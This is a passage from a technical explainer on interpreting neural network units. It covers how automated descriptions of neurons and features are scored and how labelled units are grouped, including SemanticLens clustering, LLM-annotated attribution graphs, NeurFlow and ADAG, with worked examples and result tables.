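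The explainer was a version of GPT-4o-mini that Choi and colleagues trained on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 units. The simulator was a version of Llama itself. Writing several descriptions for each unit helps because their scores vary so much. For one unit in the last layer, five candidates scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the lowest-scoring one described the tokens as terms related to technical information.

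For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 units by hand, using the simulator's scores to improve the wording. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have raised the automatic scores, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The gap narrowed, with the automatic descriptions scoring 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The researcher also tried only about three descriptions per unit, compared with 25 for the explainer. The explainer was therefore about as good as a careful person, and it cost roughly 5 cents per unit, or $21,000 for the whole model.

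These descriptions are still based on each unit's most extreme activations. Choi and colleagues found cases where the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover. They also found "bible" units that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Too broad or too narrow

Grouping units by their descriptions carries any errors in those descriptions into the groups. A unit that is active only on US states but described as "place names" may end up in a group with units for rivers and European capitals. A description that is too narrow can separate units that respond to the same things.

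Two measures separate these errors. A unit's specificity for the described concept is how often the input fits the description when the unit is active. Its sensitivity is how often the unit is active when an input fits the description. Many papers treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so they call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with a unit that is active on pets. The probe dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

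| Description | Specificity (recall) | Sensitivity (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specificity alone is not enough to distinguish "pet" from "animal", nor is sensitivity alone enough to distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". IoU, calculated here over whole pictures rather than pixels, is highest for the correct label.

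Top-activating examples can show only specificity. They include no inputs on which the unit is inactive, so they cannot show, for example, that a bear fits the description "animal" but doesn't activate the unit. They may not show specificity well either, because a unit's weaker activations can occur on quite different inputs.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured the sensitivity and specificity of 300 of OpenAI's best descriptions, all scoring at least 0.8. For sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. For specificity, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit, then had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

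On average, only 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated the unit, and 50% of the inputs that activated the unit fit its description. One unit described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which is a harsh test of descriptions written from the strongest activations. Still, within this group, descriptions with higher simulator scores did no better on the test (the correlation was −0.1).

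OpenAI's scoring helps to explain why. It used ten excerpts per unit, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". To expose the mistake, one of the random excerpts has to contain "2001". If 0.1% of all excerpts do, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

The score would therefore miss the error about 199 times out of 200, even though the unit ignores half of what its description covers.

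### Which scores can detect a bad description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this concern into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 ways of scoring a description. They began with units paired with concepts that matched them well. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added as many wrong labels as there were right ones, as if it were too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall noticeably for over 90% of units, in real image and language models as well as in simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

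This table shows how often some of the scores fell for the real units:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (all that top examples can show) | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
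| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, also passed, as did cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve plots precision against recall as the activation threshold varies.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 pictures of herons in a set of 100,000. If we wrongly label 10 more pictures "heron", recall stays at 1, because every picture that activates the unit still has the label. Accuracy, the share of all pictures where the label matches the unit's activity, falls only from 1 to 0.9999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

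If we instead remove the label from five of the herons, precision stays at 1 and IoU again falls to 0.5. The difference in average activation between pictures with the label and pictures without it barely changes, because the five unlabelled herons are averaged with 99,990 other pictures.

Whether correlation passes the researchers' tests depends on the sample. If the sample has 25 top examples and 25 random ones, as theirs did, the random half would include one of our 10 wrongly labelled pictures only about once in 400 samples. OpenAI and Transluce both used samples of this kind, and Transluce's had 20 top excerpts for every five random ones. Their scores do penalise some broad descriptions, because even a top excerpt contains many tokens on which the unit is inactive, which is how "travel" lost marks for "flew" in the example above. But a high score is little evidence that a description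 is right about related words that don't appear in those excerpts.

The researchers also checked whether each score ranked right descriptions above wrong ones, mostly for units whose true concept they knew. A perfect ranking would get 1. Correlation on a random sample did best, at 0.88. Cosine similarity came second, at 0.87, but is sensitive to a unit's average activation. IoU and F1 got 0.81. Correlation got 0.66 when it was calculated on top and random examples instead.

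For a map, the safest choice is therefore to measure correlation, F1 or IoU on a large random sample that was not used to write the descriptions. The sample has to be large because a small one may contain no activations for a rarely active unit. Reporting specificity and sensitivity separately also helps, since a single score doesn't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. If it is only practical to test on top examples, adding near misses such as "Paris" for a unit described as "US states" will catch some of the worst errors.

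An automated system can also look for near misses. *Automated Interpretability*, a teaching page, describes MAIA, in which GPT-4V plans experiments on an image unit. GPT-4V can generate a picture or edit an existing one, check the resulting activation, and use it to plan the next experiment.

### Current practice

Top examples and simulator scores are still the most common methods. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of work on language models, lists 11 studies that use simulator correlation and only three that change the activation of a unit or learned feature and look for the effect its description implies. Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is itself a model nobody fully understands, so a high score might reflect its skill at guessing more than the quality of the description. Other studies measure how well activations separate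 inputs that fit a description from inputs that don't, or compare the average activations of the two groups. Both scores failed the missing labels test.

Feldhus and Kopf also warn that descriptions depend on the prompt and the explainer model as well as the choice of probe texts, and that explainers tend to write descriptions that are too general. They see researchers moving towards combining several kinds of test. But when they wrote, there was no standard set of units with agreed descriptions for comparing methods, and most of the research covered only English.

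It is also unclear how often one description is enough for a unit, and some newer methods write several. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 OpenAI paper and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, was more hopeful in October 2026. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, he estimated that about 90% of the positive or negative ends of units had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but cautions against reading the result as a direct improvement on much lower earlier figures.

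Some researchers now describe a model's internal state at a given moment instead of labelling individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a whole list of activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. The text must carry more information for the reconstruction to improve, but the training does not directly reward the text for being true. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models partly with tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

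## Grouping units by their labels

Researchers can group labelled units by merging identical labels, using a hierarchy of concepts, clustering labels by similarity of meaning, or asking a language model to sort the labels. Each method requires choosing how general the groups should be, and the labels alone don't determine that choice.

### Identical labels

The simplest rule is to group units with identical labels. This works best when the labels come from a fixed list of concepts, because written descriptions rarely match word for word. For example, units described as "snow" and "snowy ground" would not be grouped together.

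When labels come from a fixed list, whoever writes the list decides in advance how general the groups will be. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) labelled units in a version of ResNet-50 from a list of several hundred concepts. Of the 2,048 units in the last layer they labelled, 146 matched "dog". The next largest groups were "insect" with 34 units, "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31.

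ImageNet, the network's training data, has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so many of the 146 units may help distinguish breeds. The list contains no breeds, so these units all end up in one group. If it had included breeds such as "husky" and "poodle", the same network would seem to have many small dog groups instead.

### A hierarchy of concepts

In a hierarchy, each concept sits under a broader one: a husky is a dog, and a dog is an animal. To form groups, one picks a level and replaces every label with the broader concept at that level. Here are six invented units, sorted at three levels of a hierarchy and also by setting, which is not a level of the hierarchy at all:

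| Label | Kind | Family | Category | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Dog | Dog family | Animal | Cold places |
| Poodle | Dog | Dog family | Animal | None |
| Wolf | Wolf | Dog family | Animal | Cold places |
| Parrot | Parrot | Parrot family | Animal | Tropics |
| Snow | Snow | Snow | Scenery | Cold places |
| Beach | Beach | Beach | Scenery | Tropics |

"Husky" and "wolf" fall in the same group when we sort by family, but not when we sort by kind. "Snow" joins them only when we sort by setting, which also separates "husky" from "poodle". The groupings in all four columns reasonably reflect what the words mean. How later layers use the units determines which grouping matches the units' functions in the network.

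Suppose the training photographs often showed wolves in snow, and the network calculates its score for "wolf" as

2 × wolf + snow − 2 × husky

The "wolf" and "snow" units raise this score, and no column has a group with just those two. The "dog family" group also mixes units with opposite effects. If the wolf and husky units both output 2 and the snow unit outputs 3, the score is 4 + 3 − 4 = 3. Doubling both dog-family activations gives 8 + 3 − 8, which is still 3, so the group seems to have no influence on the score. Doubling the wolf unit alone raises it to 7. Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to group units by influence instead of by label, and it keeps such opposing units apart.

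Real networks also combine concepts that a hierarchy separates. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to ResNet-50's predictions and found that units for snow helped the network recognise shovels. Their list puts "snow" under scenes, with "sea" and "sky", and tools such as "hammer" under objects.

A word can also have more than one place in a hierarchy. In the same list, "mouse" is both an animal and an object, and "fur" is an animal part while "fur texture" is a texture. A tiny difference in score could therefore determine whether a unit that responds to fur is grouped with animal parts or with textures.

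Broad categories are more useful for comparing layers or networks. Dreyer and colleagues found more units for colours and textures in ResNet-50's early layers and more for animals and objects in its later ones, as Bau and colleagues had found in older networks. They also found that a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had more units for whole animals and fewer for animal parts. These comparisons only count labels, so they don't require the units in a category to work together.

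### Clustering by similarity of meaning

A clustering algorithm can form groups without a hierarchy if each unit has a position in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Dreyer and colleagues' method, SemanticLens, uses a model of the CLIP type to provide the positions:

1. Find the images that activate a unit most, and crop each one to the part that matters to the unit. They used 50 images per unit for their maps.

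2. Turn each crop into a list of numbers with the CLIP model, and average the lists. The average is the unit's position.

3. Run k-means, an algorithm that divides the units into k clusters. It tries to make the squared distances between the units and the average position of their cluster add up to as little as possible.

4. Name each cluster with the two concepts from the list that lie closest to its average position.

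This method groups units by their top examples and then names the groups. The number of clusters, k, sets how general the groups are. Dreyer and colleagues used 60 clusters for an overview of ResNet-50 and 160 for a more detailed map. With 2,048 units, an average cluster has 34 or 13 units.

Changing k can do more than merge or split clusters. Suppose that each position has only two numbers, the first for how dog-like the examples are and the second for how cold the scenes look:

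| Unit | Dog-like | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 0 |
| Husky | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wolf | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 |

With k = 3, the best division puts husky with wolf and leaves poodle and snow on their own. The squared distances add up to 0.04. With k = 2, the best division pairs husky with poodle and wolf with snow, for a total of 0.40. Grouping poodle with husky and wolf would give 0.43. Reducing the number of groups therefore separates husky from wolf. Moving up a hierarchy never separates units that were already together, but k-means computes a new division for each k, so a map with 60 clusters may not be the 160-cluster map with some clusters merged.

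Backgrounds can also affect the groups. If most of the photographs that activate the husky unit were taken in snow, the unit's position moves towards "snow" even if it responds only to the dog. Cropping the images reduces this problem, and averaging helps when the backgrounds vary.

But clustering can make an unexpected group stand out. On one map of a ResNet-50, a cluster of units for Chinese text lay far from everything else. Dreyer and colleagues identify the text as a known accidental pattern in ImageNet, where it appears in photographs of unrelated things.

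Dreyer and colleagues warn that units close together in this space may still have different functions. They give the example of a network that has to distinguish zebras from striped boarfish, which may need to treat the two animals' stripes very differently.

### Asking a language model to sort the descriptions

A language model can group units by reading their written descriptions, and it can adjust the groups to a particular question. Patel, Zhang and Hu tested this on attribution graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). An attribution graph shows which units or learned features contributed to one output and how strongly they influenced each other. To make the graph readable, researchers gather the features into named groups called supernodes. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

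Patel and colleagues traced Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using transcoder features. They gave the describing and sorting to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model:

1. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five text excerpts that activate it, along with the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. It writes a short description.

2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and leaves irrelevant features out.

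3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing group, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.

4. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

During the sorting, GPT-5 mini also receives the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. Under the instructions, how general the groups are depends on the prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", several neighbouring states might share a group while Texas has its own group. The instructions also separate "Texas" from "say Texas", the name for features that make Gemma more likely to output the word.

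Seeing the prompt makes it easier for GPT-5 mini to choose useful groups. But the model can already recall that Dallas is in Texas, so it might form the groups that the expected reasoning calls for. Patel and colleagues reduced this risk, but didn't remove it, by instructing the model to take group names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt.

They used two tests to compare the groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, the model reads ten excerpts and has to pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on feature detection and 50% on text detection.

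| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups were at least as coherent as the human ones, but their lead in feature detection is partly due to how the test works. GPT-5 mini formed its groups from feature descriptions, and feature detection checks whether those descriptions fit together. A person can also follow the links in the graph, and may have good reason to group features whose descriptions look different. On text detection, the human groups and the top-50 groups scored almost the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-5 mini, the human groups scored slightly higher on that test (72.0%)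 than the groups made from all features (70.9%).

Next, Patel and colleagues checked whether the groups contained a reasoning step they expected to find. They wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. To answer, the model has to get from the city to its state or country and then to the capital. In 97 cases, the pipeline produced a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, the graph had features for it but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the third the graph had none.

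They then found that setting these groups' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and that doubling them raised it, including on prompts the model had originally got wrong. So for this task, they have evidence that the groups affect the model's output, as well as that the units in each group respond similarly.

On the capitals prompts, the same pipeline grouped only 21.6% of Gemma's raw MLP neurons, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. Some groups were missing from the neuron graphs. For the question about the state containing Burlington, for example, the "Vermont" group appeared only in the transcoder graph.

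Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons have no clear concept. The percentages exaggerate the difference, though, because the researchers kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 transcoder features. The extra neurons would tend to be less influential, and the instructions say to leave out anything irrelevant. In absolute numbers, the pipeline grouped 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

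Finally, they looked for surprises by using the pipeline to annotate graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. Another language model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten of the graphs by hand and found two interesting. One prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". The graph had groups for rivers, although the prompt never mentioned water. When the model continued the passage, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River, so it may have represented the river before it wrote "Fork".

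### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

The capitals task suits label-based grouping because its intermediate step has a name. Arithmetic is harder to group this way because its steps are operations on numbers. Patel and colleagues looked for the structure of addition described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In that account, two pathways work in parallel. One adds single digits exactly, and the other estimates the rough size of the answer. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

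Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 groups. A language model then sorted the group names by what they described:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text, such as particular digits or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number as output | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
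| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Typical group names were "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". In the two graphs that Patel and colleagues show, no group represents carrying a digit, estimating the size of the answer or looking up a sum. Such a map shows that the model uses number features when it adds, but not how it computes the answer.

Yet the groups did well on the coherence tests. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, they scored 87% on feature detection, higher than the human groups scored on the earlier set of prompts, and 70% on text detection.

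An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 using four features, and that we describe each feature from the ordinary web text that activates it:

| Feature | Part in the addition | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detects a 6 and a 9 as last digits, and promotes answers ending in 5 | Numbers in dates |
| B | Detects that the second number ends in 9, and activates A | Numbers in prices |
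| C | Detects that the sum is roughly 90 to 100, and promotes answers in that range | Numbers in dates |
| D | Detects that the first number is about 36, and activates C | Numbers in prices |

A and B work out the last digit, while C and D estimate the size. Grouping them by description puts A with C and B with D, so both groups mix the two pathways. The mixed groups would still pass feature detection easily. A judge given the group "numbers in dates" and ten descriptions only has to pick the one about numbers in dates, when the others are about things like line breaks and the word "the".

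The wrong answers make the test even easier. Patel and colleagues drew them from features that the pipeline had left ungrouped, so the test doesn't check whether a feature belongs in one group rather than another. A single group called "numbers" containing all four features would also pass, as would the correct groups with a description such as "numbers in dates and prices". The score is high in every case, so it gives no reason to prefer the correct division.

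Both tests use only the descriptions of the features and the texts that activate them. Neither uses the connections between features or measures how the answer changes when a group's activations change. The descriptions do take into account the tokens a feature promotes, but in the arithmetic graphs this mostly led to names about producing some number. An intervention could separate the pathways, since switching off A and B should disturb the last digit of the answer but not its rough size.

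It is less certain that the pipeline missed an existing mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, and Gemma-2-2B may add in another way. In the two graphs that Patel and colleagues show, the model also writes the answer one digit at a time, so each graph explains only the first digit, such as the 5 in 519, which depends little on exact last digits. Still, the model must somehow compute the first digit of the sum from the two numbers, and almost none of the group names describe how.

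The descriptions, rather than the sorting, may also be the problem. A feature that detects a 6 and a 9 as last digits may look like a feature for years or prices when the examples come from ordinary text. Patel and colleagues think better instructions for both steps might recover the structure. They also point out that their sorting ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the flow of influence between features, which a person reading the graph can use.

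### Merging features with the same role and name

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, merge features only if their labels are identical, but they get the labels differently. They measure each feature's activations on a few sentences related to the prompt, instead of collecting its top examples from a large body of text. For the Dallas question, these sentences include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". A language model writes the sentences, and the remaining steps follow fixed rules.

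The rules first give each feature one of four roles:

- A **dictionary** feature is most active on the same word each time, such as "Texas".
- A **concept** feature is most active on several related words.
- A **relationship** feature is active across most of the sentence.
- A **say-X** feature is most active on small words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular word X. It must also be in layer 7 or later.

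A feature's name is usually the word on which it is most active. For a say-X feature, it is the nearest meaningful word within seven tokens. One feature in layer 20 was most active on "is" in the Dallas question and could have been mistaken for a detector of that word. In the other sentences, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so its name under these rules is "Say (capital)".

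Features with the same role and name form a group. In the Dallas graph, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". Requiring the same role prevents some bad merges, such as merging a feature that detects "Austin" with one that promotes it as output. But four roles may be too few. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by the same measurements, three standard methods gave estimates of 8, 10 and 13 clusters.

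They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they tried to turn a question about Oakland into one about Dallas by suppressing the groups labelled "Oakland", "California" and "Sacramento" and amplifying those labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin". The swap succeeded if the model then named Austin.

Amplifying enough features might change the answer whatever their labels, so the labelled groups need controls for comparison. One control used random features, matched for number and layer. Another used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

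| Question | Labelled groups, best combination | Labelled groups, all at once | Most influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 43.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

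The first column of results is the paper's headline figure, but it favours the labelled groups because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of them for each swap and kept the best, while they tested each control set only as a whole. The second column is a fairer comparison because it uses all the labelled groups together, with a similar search for the best strength. The labelled groups still did better than the controls, though by much less for books. For paintings, the control based on influence covered only 56 of the 90 swaps, and its difference from the labelled groups could be due to chance. The paper also gives different values for some figures elsewhere, such as 50.0% for products.

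Labels help by letting researchers choose which groups to steer together. Steering only the state and capital groups worked better than also steering the city group, probably because the city features concern what the model reads rather than what it should answer. In an early version of the control, with Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as a starting point, steering the 21 most influential features succeeded for 63% of states when the features kept their labels and Birardi and Paulo could try different combinations, but for only 6% when the features were treated as a single unlabelled set.

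Of those 49 swaps, 40 succeeded with the automatic groups and 38 with groups made by a person. The person's groups used an average of 4 amplified features per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the person's groups, none of the swaps worked.

Removing the original answer was much easier than producing the new one. Random features suppressed the original capital in 83% of attempts, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. For the other three kinds of question, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. Suppressing the right answer is therefore weak evidence that a group is labelled correctly. This also applies to the capitals test by Patel and colleagues, although they also found that doubling a group raised the probability of the right answer, which random disruption is less likely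 to do.

Some failed swaps show where a group's name was too general. Amplifying the "Kansas" group in a question about Vermont made the model answer with Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features did concern Kansas, but they seem to have represented its cities in general. Birardi and Paulo also amplified the company group for Oculus, hoping to get the name of its founder, but the model produced "Rift", the company's headset.

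These groups are also specific to a prompt. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two cities, the rules put it in the same group 77% of the time. In another 16% of cases its group changed with the answer, for instance from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and in the remaining 7% the two groups had no clear relation. For books, the groups had no clear relation in 40% of cases, though Birardi and Paulo think trouble matching literary names inflated that figure. A single map of the whole network would therefore need a way to handle features whose group changes from prompt to prompt.

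## Grouping units by behaviour and labelling the groups afterwards

Researchers can also group units before labelling them, by measuring how each unit behaves, clustering the units that behave alike, and then naming each cluster. Because the descriptions come last, a bad one cannot put a unit in the wrong group, though it can still mislead people about what the group does. Units with no good label of their own can also end up in the same group as the units they work with.

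Units can "behave alike" by responding to similar inputs, having similar effects, or both. The main methods use different definitions, and each method's definition limits what we can learn from its groups.

### Image units that share a facet

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, group the units of an image network for one class at a time. For the class "bee", the procedure goes as follows:

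1. Collect images that the network classifies as bees and cut them into patches of three sizes: the whole image, half its width and height, and a quarter. This gives about 2,500 patches.

2. Find the 50 patches that most activate the network's output unit for "bee".

3. Find the 16 units in an earlier layer that most influence how the output unit responds to those patches.

4. Split each of these units' own top 50 patches into facets. To do this, describe every patch by the average activation of each channel in a layer, and cluster the patches with similar activations.

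5. Cluster the facets of all 16 units in the same way. Units with facets in the same cluster form a group.

6. Show the group's patches to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, and have it write a caption for what they have in common.

7. Treat the 16 units as new targets and repeat the procedure further back in the network.

Ideally, step 3 would select the 16 units whose removal most changes the target's top 50 patches. Testing every set of 16 would take far too long, so Cao and colleagues estimate each unit's influence with integrated gradients, which raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up how much each unit changes the target. They keep the 16 units with the largest influence, whether positive or negative.

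Steps 4 and 5 can find groups that would be missed if each unit had only one label. Suppose unit A responds to dog ears and, less often, to petals, while unit B responds to leaves and, less often, to petals. If each unit is labelled by its most common patches, A is labelled "dog ears" and B is labelled "leaves", so there is no petal group. Clustering their facets puts A and B together in a petal group, and B can also join a leaf group.

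The number of facets comes from the silhouette score, which compares how close each patch is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. The search starts at two clusters, so even a unit with one clear meaning gets at least two facets, although step 5 may merge them.

NeurFlow chooses units by their influence but groups them by how similarly they respond. A petal group could therefore contain one unit that raises the "bee" score and another that lowers it. Cao and colleagues calculate the strength of the link between two groups by adding signed influences, so opposing units can partly cancel out and make an important group look weak.

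### Testing the image groups

Cao and colleagues tested the chosen units on 50 random classes in the image networks ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. In one test they switched off only the chosen units, and in the other they switched off everything else in the same layers. They then repeated both tests with equal numbers of random units.

Switching off the chosen units consistently reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, it reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random units had very little effect. Keeping only the chosen units preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones. Accuracy in this second test was less stable with 4 or 8 units per target than with 16.

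These results support the choice of units, though random units are an easy baseline to beat when the chosen ones were picked for their influence. They aren't evidence for how the units were grouped, because the tests switched off or kept the whole set at once. Dividing the same units differently would have given the same result.

The evidence about individual groups comes from a few examples. In a late layer of ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found three groups for the class "bee", which they interpret as pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. An earlier study argued from image captions that the network relies on flower petals to recognise bees, but the correlation between captions and predictions could not show that petals cause the network's mistakes.

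To check, they took images that the network had wrongly classified as bees and scored each group on them. The score is the geometric mean of the units' activations, each divided by that unit's maximum. For three units at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their maximum, it is

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7)^(1/3) = 0.80

If the last unit drops to 0.01, the score falls to 0.19, so a high score requires all the units to be active. The score uses only the five units closest to the group's centre, because one badly placed unit can lower it sharply. A group's name may therefore fit its central units better than the rest.

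Most of the misclassified images scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. Switching off the groups for these features changed the predictions from "bee" to another class, while switching off random units made almost no difference. Cao and colleagues then looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they switched off each group. These images contained the feature in the group's name, which links the name to the group's effect on the score, a link that the whole-set tests could not establish.

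For the classes "bald eagle" and "great white shark", switching off the top two groups also changed the predictions substantially. Switching off groups built from units chosen by an earlier method, NeuCEPT, made no difference for these two classes. But three classes are too few to estimate how often a NeurFlow group has the effect its caption suggests. The instructions also allow GPT-4o to ignore patches that don't fit the common theme, so a caption need not describe every patch.

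### What drives a language unit and what it does

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to use both response and effect. For each unit in an attribution graph, it calculates two lists of numbers:

- The **input profile** contains the amount that each token of the prompt contributed to the unit's activation.
- The **output profile** contains the amount that the unit raised or lowered the score of each of the model's five most likely next tokens.

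Both are based on gradients, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient of a token's score gives the unit's contribution to that token. If the activation is 2 and the gradient of the score for "Austin" is 1.5, the contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Nonlinear functions complicate this because the gradient can change with the activation. ADAG therefore treats each function as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value for that prompt. This makes the output profile an estimate of the unit's effect, and measuring the actual effect requires changing the activation.

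The input profile covers the whole prompt because a unit's activation often depends on distant text. To measure this, Arora and colleagues took 128 random units from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the web excerpts that activated each one most. They then calculated how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less of it in later layers.

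Labels based on top examples can miss why a unit is active, because the examples mark the tokens on which it is active, and those may not be the tokens that made it active. For example, one unit might be active on the word "Answer" if the question mentioned Dallas, and another might be active on the same word if the question asked for a capital. An explainer might label both "the word Answer", and grouping by label would then merge them. If the excerpt is too short, it may not even include "Dallas".

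The active token can be a poor guide to what a group does. ADAG found two groups whose input descriptions mention only the token "Answer", but one promotes the names of states and the other suppresses correct answers to geography questions.

Labels from top examples are therefore safest in the first few layers. In later layers, an explainer needs longer excerpts and ideally an estimate of which earlier tokens mattered. Even ADAG's profiles are incomplete, because they leave out a special token at the start of every text, which accounts for most of the input contribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect that the token's large share comes from how attention works and has little to do with meaning.

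A unit can also affect distant tokens. In Llama's first layer, the unit that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time. The words directly after a token that activates a unit may therefore not be the ones the unit promotes.

### Combining the two similarities

To compare two units on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists in the same proportions, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for exact opposites. The overall similarity is the harmonic mean of a and b, with negative values set to zero:

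S = 2 × max(0, a) × max(0, b) / (max(0, a) + max(0, b))

ADAG averages S over all the prompts in which both units appear. Here are two invented units that respond to the same words but have opposite effects:

| | Input from "capital" | Input from "state" | Input from "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | +2 | +1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 | −1 | −2 |

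The input profiles are identical, so a = 1. For the output profiles,

b = (2 × −1 + 1 × −2) / (√5 × √5) = −0.8

The formula replaces −0.8 with 0, so S = 0 and the two units have no similarity. An ordinary average would give 0.1. Joining the two lists into one of five numbers would give a cosine similarity of 77/86, or 0.90, because the large input values outweigh the opposite effects. Clustering on the joined lists could easily group these two units together.

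The harmonic mean also keeps S low when the effects are merely unrelated. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6. Two units need both similar inputs and similar effects to get a high score.

ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with high similarity inside them and low similarity between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups by hand.

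Arora and colleagues compared this with other methods on questions about state capitals:

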